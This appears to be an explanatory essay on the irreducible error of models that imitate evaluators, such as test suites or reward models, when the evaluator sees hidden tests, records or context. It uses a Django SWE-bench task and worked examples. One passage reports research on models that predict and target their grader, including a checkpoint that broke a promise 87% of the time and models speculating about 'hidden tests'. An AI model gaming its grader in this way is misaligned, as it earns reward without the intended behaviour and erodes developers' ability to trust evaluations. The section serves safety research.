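# Irreducible error when an evaluator uses information its imitator never sees

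## What does a grader see that its imitator does not?

Irreducible error is the part of a predictor's error that a better model, more data or more computing power cannot remove, because the information the predictor receives does not fully determine the answer. In classification, the lowest achievable error rate is called the Bayes error. The same limit applies when developers train a model to reproduce the verdicts of an evaluator, such as a test suite, a model with an answer key or a human reviewer. The evaluator often uses information that its imitator never sees. If the verdict depends on that information, the imitator will sometimes be wrong, however good it becomes.

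The first example is a bug in Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites. In *SelectDateWidget can crash with OverflowError*, Slak reported that a visitor could crash the server by submitting the year 1234567821345678. Django's date-selection widget passed that number directly to Python's date constructor, which raised an error that nothing caught. The report describes the crash and its cause, but not what the widget should return instead.

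The bug later became a task in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real repair jobs for coding agents. The benchmark grades each proposed code change, or patch, by running tests that the agent never sees. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) points out that the test for this task accepts only one return value, the string "0-0-0". For other impossible dates, the widget returns what the user entered. A patch that does the same for enormous years fixes the crash, but the test rejects it.

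Suppose a second model has to predict the verdict from the bug report and the patch alone. It can work out that both patches stop the crash, but nothing it reads mentions the requirement for "0-0-0". It might still get the answer right. Aggarwal and Hu note that an agent passing such a task has guessed the detail, inferred it from the surrounding code or recalled it from training. A model that can neither infer nor recall the detail has to guess.

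### Notation

The *grader* is the evaluator, and the *imitator* is the model that predicts its verdicts. The *shared input*, x, is everything both of them see, which here is the bug report and the patch. The *hidden information*, z, is what the grader consults but the imitator does not see when it makes its prediction, which here is the test file. The verdict is a function of both, G(x, z), and equals 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. This definition also covers inconsistent graders. If a tired reviewer passes an essay on Monday and fails it on Friday, whatever caused the change is part of z.

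The central quantity is the *pass probability*, the chance that the grader passes an item given the shared input only:

η(x) = P( G(x, z) = 1 | x )

In *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026) also write η(x) for the probability of the positive class given the input x. They note that when the input leaves the class uncertain, even a perfect predictor misclassifies some items. The lowest average error that any imitator can reach from x is the *error floor*, and it depends only on how η(x) is distributed across items.

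η(x) is a probability even though the Django test is fixed and always gives the same result on a given patch, because the imitator sees only x and is uncertain about that result. Among all the items that have the same x, some come with a test that passes them and some with a test that fails them, and η(x) is the share that pass. It is also the probability of a pass that an ideal reader would give after seeing x, with unlimited time and full knowledge of how people tend to write such tests, but without this particular test.

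η is therefore a property of the grading arrangement, not of any one imitator, and it changes when the imitator is shown more. *SWE-World* (2026) describes a reward model that receives the unit tests along with the patch and writes a simulated test report before giving its verdict. For such a model, "0-0-0" is part of x. The model has the contents of the tests but lacks the results of actually running them.

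### Four kinds of hidden information

*Hidden tests* are the cleanest example of information that a grader sees and its imitator does not. In benchmarks built like SWE-bench, they come from the change that originally fixed the bug. A patch must pass evaluation tests, which fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, and regression tests, which check that existing behaviour survives. Developers wrote most of the evaluation tests to confirm one fix, without trying to accept every valid one. Some are therefore *overspecified*, meaning they require a detail that the task description leaves open, as the Django test does. Separate audits have examined how common this is.

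*Execution records* matter when the grader is evaluating an agent that acts in a software environment. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) describe an agent that emails a slide deck to a group, as its user asked. The transcript looks like routine office work, but the group's membership list, which can only be seen by inspecting the environment, includes an address outside the company.

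Their experiment kept the judging model and the definition of harm fixed, but gave the judge either the agent's transcript or the state of the environment afterwards. Across three test environments, both versions gave a verdict on 127 real harms. Both caught 66, only the state-reading judge caught 33, only the transcript-reading judge caught 10, and both missed 18. The 33 may not all be cases of missing information. In two of the environments, the transcript-reading judge missed 31 harms and justified 27 of those verdicts by appealing to authorization, instructions or routine, which suggests that the transcript sometimes showed the act but the judge treated it as acceptable.

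*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grades agents from execution traces, the audit logs of the services the agents used, and snapshots of the environment after each run. A plain language-model judge missed 44% of the safety violations that this pipeline found. But the two differ in method as well as evidence, because the pipeline checks actions against fixed lists of forbidden ones. So 44% is a poor estimate of how many violations an imitator would miss only because it can't see the records.

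A grader may see the *correct answer*, which lets it compare a response with the answer instead of solving the problem itself. Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Graders Should Cheat*, gave language-model graders material that the models under evaluation did not get, including reference solutions and marking guidelines. On Vibe-Eval, a set of questions about images, reference answers helped more than any other material, raising the graders' correlation with human ratings by over 0.20. On RewardBench, where the task is to pick the response that people preferred, guidelines alone raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 88.1% to 94.4%.

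An answer key may give the value of a definite integral, but a strong enough imitator can compute that value from the integral. Such hidden information is *recoverable* because the shared input determines it. The "0-0-0" in the Django test is not recoverable, because the only information in the report is that the page crashes.

*A human grader's own context* is the last kind, and the hardest to list in full. Developers commonly tune chatbots with a reward model, an imitator trained on people's comparisons of possible answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects those comparisons without reaching the reward model. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well-off. Most of these customers would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American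 aid programme for low-income students. The reward model receives the question and the answer but not the grader's income, so it learns to rank the grant low for everybody.

Income is only one example of hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count facts that the person knows but the dataset omits (such as the day of the week), the mixing of ratings made under different instructions, differences between annotators, and plain inconsistency. They conclude that preference learning nearly always involves some hidden context, which seems right.

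### Why people build imitators

An imitator usually lacks the grader's information because that information is hard to obtain. Running tests requires a working copy of the software and a good test suite, and the result is only a pass or fail. An *execution-free verifier*, a model that judges code without running it, needs neither and gives a graded score. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) built a verifier that fits the definition of an imitator almost exactly. They labelled records of coding agents at work by whether the final patch passed the tests, then trained a model to read a record and answer yes or no. The verifier's score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", which estimates η(x). When the verifier picked the best of 32 attempts by the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved rose from 51.6%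 to 62.0%.

Others want to predict a reviewer's verdict or a test suite's result early enough to act on it. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) score coding agents partway through a job so that runs likely to fail can be stopped early. Their ideal forecast is again η(x), here the probability that the finished run passes, with the transcript so far as x. The hidden part includes the agent's later actions, which have not happened yet.

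Their results suggest that an imitator can be useful without being very accurate. In their training experiments, the early scores agreed with the real test results on only about 60–65% of pairs. Yet a small model trained on those scores solved 51.6% of held-out tasks, compared with 49.7% for one trained on full runs with real tests, and used about half as many tokens during training. The scores still depended indirectly on real tests, because their criteria came from earlier runs with real verdicts.

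Safety researchers study this question because the model under training may itself be predicting its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model a reward-seeker to the degree that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeker that predicts the grader correctly earns the same high reward as a model that has the goals its developers intended, so training does not penalize the reward-seeker, and behaviour alone does not distinguish the two.

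Højmark and colleagues trained copies of one model on synthetic documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards. They used checkpoints from OpenAI's o3 training run that had received no safety training. A late checkpoint broke an explicit promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after training on documents in which it rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the written reasoning of models from the same run included speculation about what "hidden tests" might check.

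In the limiting case of this worry, a model that could always predict the verdict could collect full reward whatever its motives. If part of the verdict depends on something x does not determine, no model can do this, however capable. That is not purely a gain for safety, because an unpredictable grader may also fail good work, as the Django test does.

### Scoring a prediction

This field commonly uses three measures of error, which behave differently enough that each has its own lower bound. For example, an imitator might give a patch an 80% chance of passing.

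The *share of wrong verdicts* is how often the forecast is wrong when anything above 50% is read as a "pass". It is easy to understand, but it does not reflect how confident the forecast was, so forecasts of 51% and 99% are treated the same.

*Squared error*, or the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the patch passes and 0.64 if it fails, so lower is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the rule to Brier, who in 1950 sought a score that forecasters could not exploit by reporting dishonestly.

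*Log loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. A forecast that gives a pass 80% probability has a loss of 0.32 bits after a pass and 2.32 bits after a fail. The loss grows without limit as the forecast approaches certainty in the wrong outcome, and it is infinite if an imitator gives a pass zero probability and a pass occurs.

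Log loss leads to *entropy*, the standard measure of how uncertain an outcome is. For an event with probability p,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is the average log loss of a forecaster who knows the true probability and states it, so it measures the uncertainty that remains when the forecaster makes no mistake. It is 1 bit for a fair coin, about 0.47 bits for a 90/10 event and 0 for a certainty. Waghmare and Ziegel define an entropy for every scoring rule in the same way, as the expected penalty of a forecast that matches the true probabilities.

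### A worked example

In a hypothetical stream of coding submissions, x determines the verdict for 70% of the items, because the patch either plainly leaves the bug in place or repairs it in the only way the task allows. For these items η(x) is 0 or 1, and a good enough imitator never errs.

In the other 30%, the task leaves open a choice between two acceptable behaviours. The submission adopts one of them and is otherwise correct, but the hidden test accepts only one. The test accepts the conventional choice 60% of the time and the unconventional choice the other 40%, and x contains no information about which it will accept. A submission that made the conventional choice therefore has η(x) = 0.6, and one that made the other has η(x) = 0.4. Even if the imitator identifies the submission's choice and has the exact odds, it cannot determine the verdict. These numbers are chosen for simple arithmetic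 and are not estimates for any benchmark. The Django task falls in this 30%, and the patch that followed the widget's existing behaviour failed its hidden test.

An imitator could do better if the example were changed in either of two ways. First, a single unpublished rubric could settle the open choice for every task. That secret would be *fixed*, so the imitator could learn it from past verdicts, whereas with a *per-instance* secret, drawn afresh for each task, it can learn only the odds of each choice. Second, x could determine which choice the test demands, but only through a very long calculation. The imitator would then lack computation rather than information, and a more powerful one could close the gap.

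## How much error remains when the imitator is as good as possible?

In the 70/30 stream of submissions, an imitator with unlimited data and computing power would still get 12% of the verdicts wrong. For any grader, this minimum error is the lowest expected error that a forecast can achieve on each item, averaged over all the items.

### Deriving the floor

Take an item whose pass probability is η. An imitator that answers "pass" is wrong with probability 1 − η, and one that answers "fail" is wrong with probability η. The better answer has an error of min(η, 1 − η), and picking between the two at random can't beat it. Averaged over the stream, the lowest possible share of wrong verdicts is

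E[ min(η(X), 1 − η(X)) ]

where X is an item drawn at random and E is the average over such draws. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, credit this formula to Cover in 1968. Giving the less likely answer adds |2η − 1| to the error on an item, so choosing the wrong side costs almost nothing when η is close to one half.

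For squared error, the imitator states a probability q. Its expected score on the item is

η(1 − q)² + (1 − η)q² = (q − η)² + η(1 − η)

Both sides multiply out to η − 2ηq + q². The term (q − η)² is zero when the imitator predicts q = η. The remaining term, η(1 − η), does not contain q, so no prediction can reduce it. The minimum expected error is therefore E[η(X)(1 − η(X))], the average variance of the verdict that remains once x is known.

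Log loss separates in a similar way:

−η log₂ q − (1 − η) log₂(1 − q) = H(η) + D(η‖q)

Here H(η) is the entropy of the verdict, and D(η‖q) = η log₂(η/q) + (1 − η) log₂((1 − η)/(1 − q)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the penalty for stating q when the true probability is η. The penalty is never negative because ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t. This means η ln(q/η) + (1 − η) ln((1 − q)/(1 − η)) is at most (q − η) + (η − q) = 0, and D is the negative of that sum, converted to bits. D is zero only when q = η. The floor is therefore E[H(η(X))], the *conditional entropy* of the verdict given the item, written H(G|X).

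In the 70/30 stream, the settled 70% of items add nothing to any of these averages. The open 30% have η = 0.6 or 0.4, and each of the three formulas gives the same result for both values.

| Measure | Floor on an open item | Floor for the whole stream |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong verdicts | min(0.6, 0.4) = 0.4 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% |
| Squared error | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.072 |
| Log loss | H(0.6) ≈ 0.97 bits | 0.3 × 0.97 ≈ 0.29 bits |

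### Where the idea came from

Engineers met this limit when they built machines to read print. In 1957 C. K. Chow, of the Burroughs Corporation, asked how a machine should identify numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques when worn printing and electrical noise distort the signal. His paper, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), applied the statistician Abraham Wald's decision theory. The designer assigns a loss to each kind of mistake, and the machine makes the decision with the lowest expected loss given the signal. Chow called this rule the Bayes strategy and its expected loss the Bayes risk.

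Chow's machine could also refuse to answer. He showed that, for a given refusal rate, it makes the fewest errors by refusing the signals whose most likely reading is least certain. An imitator that refused the open 30% of the coding stream would make no errors on the rest, but someone would still have to run the tests on the refused items.

Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest neighbor pattern classification*, defined the Bayes probability of error as the minimum over all decision rules. They compared it with the error of a crude rule that copies the label of the most similar past example. With enough examples, the nearest one has almost the same η as the new item. If the two verdicts are otherwise independent, they disagree with probability 2η(1 − η). The crude rule's error therefore approaches 2E[η(1 − η)], twice the squared-error floor. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and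 Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, restates that this is at most 2R\*(1 − R\*), where R\* is the Bayes probability of error.

With unlimited past verdicts, copying would get 14.4% of verdicts wrong on the coding stream, against 12% for the best possible imitator. Even this crude method would add only 2.4 percentage points to the error that no imitator can avoid.

### When the floor is zero, and what can lower it

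All three per-item formulas are zero when η is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The floor is an average of these values, so it is zero exactly when x determines the verdict for all items except a set with total probability zero. If the floor is zero under one measure, it is therefore zero under the other two.

In pattern recognition, this is the case of non-overlapping classes. Devroye and Lugosi (1995), in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning*, note that the learning theory inspired by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant originally assumed that classes do not overlap. Guarantees that rely on this assumption do not apply to a grader whose hidden tests settle open choices.

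Processing x cannot lower the error floor. Let T(x) be anything computed from x, such as a summary, an embedding or ten thousand words of reasoning about the patch. An imitator given only T(x) can do no better than the best imitator given x, which could compute T(x) itself. Giving the imitator both x and T(x) doesn't help either, because the pass probability given both is still η(x). The same is true of adding random numbers drawn independently of the grader.

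Processing the imitator's input can raise the floor by discarding information. Suppose half of the open submissions make the conventional choice and half make the unconventional one, but the imitator reads a summary that omits the choice. Every open submission then has a pass probability of 0.5, and the floor for wrong verdicts rises from 12% to 15%.

The proof covers only computation on x, so it does not cover web search. An imitator with web access could look up the project's later history and find the original fix, which x did not contain.

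*Revealing part of z* can only lower the floor or leave it unchanged, because the best possible imitator can ignore the extra information. A real model, however, may get worse when it has more to read. Jensen's inequality gives a second argument for why the floor can't rise. Let w be the revealed part. The old pass probability η(x) is the average of the new ones, η(x, w), over the possible values of w. All three error formulas are concave functions of η, meaning that their graphs bend downwards or run straight. The average of a concave function's values is never above its value at the average, so the expected error after the reveal is no higher than before.

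For squared error and log loss, the graph curves everywhere, so any information that changes the pass probability lowers the floor. The graph for wrong verdicts consists of two straight lines that meet at one half, so information that never moves the probability past one half leaves that floor unchanged. Suppose a hint about the project's testing habits moves an item from η = 0.6 to either 0.7 or 0.5, with equal chance. On average, the squared-error floor falls from 0.24 to 0.23 and the entropy from 0.97 to 0.94 bits, but the expected share of wrong verdicts stays at 0.4, the average of 0.3 and 0.5. Someone who measures only accuracy could therefore conclude that the hint was worthless.

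### Hidden information or an inconsistent grader?

Since z includes even a reviewer's tiredness, it helps to divide it up. Let Z stand for only the part that somebody could write down and hand over, such as the test file, the execution record or the answer key, and treat the rest as the grader's own randomness. Then

H(G|X) = I(G;Z|X) + H(G|X,Z)

The left side is the log-loss floor for an imitator that sees x. The last term is the floor for one that sees both x and Z, which is the noise in the grader. The middle term, the *conditional mutual information*, is by definition the difference between the two floors. It measures how many bits Z adds to what x already tells us about the verdict, and it can't be negative, by the argument about revealing information.

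The amount of hidden information has little effect on the remaining error. A hidden test file may run to thousands of lines, but a pass-or-fail verdict has at most one bit of entropy, so the file can add at most one bit of error per verdict. It adds none if every submission behaves in the same acceptable way on the details the file checks. Information the imitator could work out from what it sees, such as the value of a definite integral, also adds none, however long the computation takes.

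In the coding stream as described, the tests always give the same result on the same patch, so the noise term is zero and all 0.29 bits come from hidden information. Suppose instead that the tests are flaky, and 5% of runs return the opposite result at random. A settled item then has a pass probability of 0.95 or 0.05 instead of 1 or 0, and an open item has 0.59 or 0.41. The log-loss floor rises to about 0.49 bits, of which 0.29 is noise and 0.21 is hidden information (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). The hidden part falls from 0.29 to 0.21 bits because the test file is less informative when its results are less reliable. The floor for wrong verdicts rises to 15.8%, and an imitator that could read the tests and perfectly work out the result they should give would still be wrong 5% of the time.

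The two parts of the error have different remedies. Showing the imitator the test file removes the 0.21 bits but leaves the noise. Running each test three times and taking the majority result cuts the flip rate from 5% to about 0.7%, which removes most of the noise, but the tests stay hidden. Squared error splits the same way, with 0.058 from the hidden tests and 0.048 from the flakiness.

Whether variation in the evaluator's judgments counts as Z or as noise depends on what people record. If they logged how long the reviewer had been working, some of the Monday-to-Friday inconsistency would count as hidden information instead of noise. The total irreducible error would be the same either way for an imitator that sees neither the log nor the reviewer. The same identity applies when a student model learns from a privileged teacher, with the teacher's extra information as Z.

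### From bits to wrong verdicts

Bits of entropy are convenient to add and subtract, but developers usually want to know how often the imitator will be wrong. Robert Fano supplied the standard link in the early 1950s, while teaching a doctoral seminar at MIT. For a grader with two possible verdicts, *Fano's inequality* is

H(G|X) ≤ H(e)

where e is the error rate of any imitator that is wrong at most half the time. With more than two verdicts, the right side needs an extra term for the uncertainty about which of the other verdicts was correct.

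The proof for two verdicts uses Jensen's inequality again. The conditional entropy is the average of H(min(η, 1 − η)) over items. Because H is concave, this average is at most H(R\*), where R\* is the average of min(η, 1 − η). A worse imitator has a higher e, and H(e) increases until e reaches one half, so the bound holds for that imitator too.

The lowest achievable error rate also has an upper bound of half the conditional entropy in bits. Sason and Verdú (2017) list this bound in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, and Baladová, Chu and Chueh, and Hellman and Raviv all showed it. For two verdicts, it follows from the shape of the entropy curve, which is 0 at η = 0, 1 at η = ½ and never below the straight line between those points.

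Together, the bounds put the minimum error rate of a stream with 0.29 bits of conditional entropy between 5.1% and 14.6%. The minimum is 5.1% if every item has a 5.1% chance of an unexpected verdict, and 14.6% if 29% of items are coin flips and the rest are certain. The coding stream's minimum is 12%, near the top of the range, because its uncertainty is concentrated in items that are almost coin flips. The same amount of missing information can therefore cause nearly three times as many wrong verdicts in one stream as in another.

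Fano's inequality also gives an upper bound on H(G|X) from an imitator's error rate. If an imitator is wrong on 12% of verdicts, H(G|X) is at most H(0.12), or about 0.53 bits, which limits how much the hidden information and the noise can matter.

### What a real imitator adds to the floor

No real imitator reaches the floor. To see what separates it from the floor, write R(f) for the expected error of a predictor f and compare four predictors. The Bayes predictor f\* is the best of all. The predictor f₁ is the best that the chosen type of model can represent. The predictor f₂ is the one of that type that fits the available past verdicts best, and f₃ is the one that training actually produced. Then

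R(f₃) = R(f\*) + [R(f₁) − R(f\*)] + [R(f₂) − R(f₁)] + [R(f₃) − R(f₂)]

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation is always true. R(f\*) is the floor. The three brackets are the *approximation error* from the limits of the model class, the *estimation error* from limited data, and the *optimization error* from imperfect training. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) attributes the optimization error term to Bottou and Bousquet, who added it to study learning under a limited computing budget.

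A hypothetical imitator gets 19% of the coding stream's verdicts wrong. Irreducible error accounts for 12 of those 19 percentage points. Of the other 7, perhaps 2 arise because the model can't trace the longest chains of function calls with any setting of its weights, 4 because it trained on too few past verdicts, and 1 because training stopped early.

More computation can reduce some of these errors. A larger model, or one that reasons for longer before it answers, can represent more complicated rules, which lowers the approximation error. More training steps lower the optimization error. In the example, these changes could remove about 3 of the 19 points. Reducing the 4 points of estimation error requires more verdicts from the grader, and neither more computation nor more verdicts can reduce the 12-point floor.

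In practice, the terms interact. *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) explains that a richer class of models lowers the approximation error but can raise the estimation error through overfitting, while a larger dataset lowers the estimation error but requires more computation to train to the same precision. Computation can also help indirectly when data is limited. Bottou and Bousquet argued that when computing power is the limiting factor, training roughly on all the examples can work better than training precisely on a fraction of them.

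Overfitting is less of a worry for large neural networks than it may seem. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews bounds that depend on the size of a network's weights instead of their number, and these can remain useful when the network has more parameters than training examples. It also gives a version of the decomposition that doesn't require knowing f₂'s true error. The excess over the floor is, on average, at most the approximation error, plus twice the largest gap between training error and true error anywhere in the model class, plus the amount by which training fell short of the best fit to the data. All of these quantities measure error *above* the floor, so proving that they shrink to zero proves only that the imitator's error approaches the floor.

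We can't tell from a 19% error rate alone how much of it is the irreducible floor. Researchers who study how error falls as models grow also separate reducible from irreducible error. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, cite Henighan and colleagues (2020), who did this for transformers, the network design behind most language models. Doing the same for a grader requires estimating the floor from data, because nobody observes η(x) directly.

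### The floor moves when the submissions change

Every floor formula averages over a particular stream of items, and a model in training keeps changing that stream. Suppose 20% of the coding submissions face an open choice but also leave the bug in place. They fail whatever the hidden test demands, so they belong to the settled 70%. As the coding model improves, it fixes those bugs, and the verdicts on those submissions then depend on which choice the hidden test demands. The open share of the stream grows from 30% to 50%, and the floor for wrong verdicts rises from 12% to 20%, although neither the imitator nor the grader has changed.

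Other changes lower the floor or leave it unchanged. If the coding model finds patches that satisfy either version of the hidden test, those items become settled, which lowers the floor. If it only learns to make the conventional choice every time, it passes more often, but each open item still has a 40% chance of failing, so the floor remains at 12%. A rising pass rate is therefore a poor guide to whether verdicts are becoming more predictable. A floor that developers measure before training may not hold afterwards.

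The floor also depends on how the grader reached its verdicts. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama give an example from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs. Its makers searched the web for images of each category and then shrank them to 32 × 32 pixels, so the original labels behave as if somebody had assigned them to the full-size pictures. For a later version, CIFAR-10H, about 50 people labelled each shrunken image, and they disagreed more. Ushio and colleagues used that disagreement to estimate the Bayes error, and their estimate was higher than the error that an image model, the Vision Transformer, had achieved on the original labels. The estimate applied only to the CIFAR-10H labels, so the model's lower error on the original labels did not break a mathematical limit.

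## What does the best possible imitator output?

The best possible imitator outputs the *conditional expectation* of the verdict given x, which is the average verdict over all items that share that x. When verdicts are pass (1) or fail (0), this average is the pass probability η(x). For an open item in the coding stream where the submission made the conventional choice, the imitator outputs 0.6, while the grader, which has the test file, returns 1 or 0.

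### Why the average minimises the error

The earlier algebra for squared error assumed a verdict of 0 or 1. A short proof covers any numerical grade, such as a mark out of 100. Let G be the grade, η(x) = E[G | x] its average given x, and f(x) any prediction. Then

E[(G − f(X))²] = E[(G − η(X))²] + E[(η(X) − f(X))²]

To see this, write G − f as (G − η) + (η − f) and square it. The cross term is 2(G − η)(η − f). Once x is fixed, η − f is a constant and G − η averages zero, so the cross term also averages zero. The first term on the right doesn't involve f, and the second is zero when f = η.

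The earlier split of log loss into entropy and a penalty showed that η is the best forecast of a pass-or-fail verdict under that loss. *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* proves the same for all Bregman losses, which measure the gap between a convex curve and one of its tangent lines. Squared error and log loss are both Bregman losses. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper when the true probability is the only best report.

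Some natural losses lack this property. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, lists absolute error, |G − q|, alongside the other two. Its expected value on an item is η(1 − q) + (1 − η)q, which is linear in q and therefore lowest at q = 0 or q = 1. With η = 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.48, while a forecast of 1 has an expected loss of only 0.40. An imitator trained on absolute error therefore learns to output 0 or 1, and it gives the same output for a 60% item as for a 99% item. Counting wrong verdicts has the same effect, because the best output is always the more likely verdict.

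For a pass-or-fail grader, η(x) captures everything that x reveals about the verdict, but for a grader that gives marks, the average doesn't show how the possible marks are distributed. If an essay would earn 90 under one hidden rubric and 30 under another, and the two are equally likely, the imitator with the lowest squared error predicts 60, a mark that neither rubric would give. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture density networks*, warned that the average of several correct values need not be correct itself. One of his test problems was inverse kinematics, finding joint angles that put a robot's hand in a given place, where two good solutions can average to a bad one. He proposed a network that outputs a full probability distribution.

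Averaging also affects a student model trained to match a teacher that sees extra information, such as the reference solution. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove that, under a standard training loss, the best student outputs the teacher's next-word probabilities averaged over what the teacher might have seen. This student is at least as uncertain as the teacher is on average. If the teacher is always sure of the next word, but the word depends on a solution the student can't see, the student splits its probability between the candidates.

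### Calibrated and often wrong

Forecasts are *calibrated* when, among items given a 70% chance of passing, about 70% pass. The best possible imitator is perfectly calibrated, so 60% of the items it scores at 0.6 pass. Someone who reads each 0.6 as "pass" is wrong about the other 40%.

An imitator can be perfectly calibrated and still be inaccurate. Suppose half of the settled submissions in the coding stream pass, and half of the open ones made the conventional choice. The overall pass rate is then 50%. An imitator that outputs 0.5 for everything is also perfectly calibrated, but it gets half of the verdicts wrong, compared with 12% for the best imitator. The best imitator does better because it separates the items it can settle from the ones it can't.

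### Sampling a verdict

A language model that writes its verdict as text often samples it. If the model has learned η exactly, it writes "pass" on 60% of its attempts at a 60% item. The grader's verdict is also a pass 60% of the time, and the model's random draw has no further connection to it. The two disagree when one is a pass and the other a fail, which has probability

η(1 − η) + (1 − η)η = 2η(1 − η)

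On an open item, sampling a verdict is wrong with probability 0.48, against 0.40 for always giving the likelier verdict. Averaged over the stream, sampling gets E[2η(1 − η)] = 14.4% of verdicts wrong, compared with 12% for always giving the likelier one. Copying the most similar past verdict has the same error as sampling, so the bound that Devroye restated also applies to sampling, which never makes more than twice as many mistakes as the best imitator.

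Sampling the model several times and taking the majority verdict reduces the error a little. On an open item, three samples bring the error down from 48% to 47%, and 101 samples bring it to about 40.4%. With more samples, the majority is more likely to match the likelier verdict, but the error can't fall below 40%.

Sampling verdicts reproduces the grader's pass rate. Across many open submissions that made the conventional choice, the grader passes about 60%, as does an imitator that samples its verdicts, while an imitator that always gives the likelier verdict passes all of them. Developers who can read the model's probabilities directly, as Shum and colleagues do with their verifier, don't have to choose between sampling and always taking the likelier verdict.

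### Choosing between candidates

Suppose a coding model produces two patches for an open task, one for each acceptable choice, and both are otherwise correct. A grader who can run the hidden test always picks the patch that passes. The best possible imitator scores the conventional patch 0.6 and the other 0.4, so it picks the conventional one and succeeds 60% of the time. A random pick would succeed 50% of the time, so the imitator gains 10 percentage points over chance, a fifth of the grader's 50-point gain.

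Generating more candidates widens the gap. If each new patch is equally likely to make either choice, the chance of ending up with a passing patch is:

| Patches generated | Selected with the hidden test | Selected by the best imitator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 55% |
| 4 | 94% | 59% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 59.9% |

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives a general formula for this kind of loss. If a score has correlation ρ with true quality, picking the top-scoring of N candidates yields ρ times the gain from picking by true quality. In a simulation with 4,096 candidates and ρ = 0.5, picking by score achieved 50.2% of the possible gain. The formula is exact when score and quality are jointly normal, because standardized quality then equals ρ times the standardized score plus independent noise, which averages zero among the selected candidates.

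For the best possible imitator, ρ² is the share of the variation in quality that x explains. If hidden information accounts for half of the variation, ρ is at most about 0.71. The same rule holds in the two-patch example, even though its distribution isn't normal. The correlation between the scores (0.6 and 0.4) and the verdicts is 0.2, and the imitator gets 20% of the gain.

The relevant correlation between scores and verdicts is the one among candidates for the *same* task. Across the whole coding stream, under the assumptions used for calibration above, the best imitator's scores have a correlation of 0.84 with the verdicts. Most of that correlation comes from telling plainly broken patches from plainly correct ones, which doesn't help when both candidates work and differ only in the open choice. An imitator can therefore do very well on a benchmark of mixed submissions and still be poor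 at choosing among good ones.

*Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Its system builds checks for an office or software task from the task description and a few initial attempts, without access to the benchmark's grader. On two benchmarks, the ordering from these checks contradicted the grader's on fewer than 20% of candidate pairs, yet selection recovered only about 26% and 39% of the gap between a random pick and the best available candidate. The pairwise and selection figures aren't strictly comparable, because the pairwise figure counts ties as agreement and a jury of language models made the final ranking, using the checks as evidence. The shortfall also includes ordinary mistakes by the jury and the checks, so it isn't an estimate of the loss caused by hidden information.

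*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) divides failed selections in code generation into three kinds. In the first, no candidate is correct. In the second, a correct and an incorrect candidate give identical results on every available test. In the third, the tests separate the candidates but the selection rule picks the wrong group, which the paper treats as a failure to combine the test results well. The two-patch example would be of the third kind, because any test of the disputed behaviour separates the patches. But no selection rule could fix it, since nothing in x indicates which behaviour the hidden test accepts. Some failures that seem to come from a poor selection rule may therefore be irreducible.

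Hidden information can make success level off as candidates are added, but it can't make success fall. If the scores equal η exactly, success is the average of the highest η among the candidates, and adding a candidate can't lower the highest η. Shum and colleagues found that verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 examples could get worse as the number of candidates grew, while those trained on more than 20,000 generally improved. They attribute the decline to the small-data verifiers scoring some unfamiliar attempts too highly. This error is reducible, but a single such score can decide which candidate is selected.

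### Using the score as a reward

Suppose a developer trains a coding model with the imitator's score as its reward. On open tasks, the conventional choice scores 0.6 and the unconventional one 0.4. The model learns to always make the conventional choice and passes 60% of the hidden tests.

Training the coding model on the grader's real verdicts would produce the same behaviour on new tasks as training it on the imitator's scores, because the coding model can't see the hidden test either. Whatever it submits, its average reward is η(x) in both cases. The imitator's scores are less noisy because it always gives the same item the same score, η(x), while real verdicts on an open item vary around that average with a variance of 0.24.

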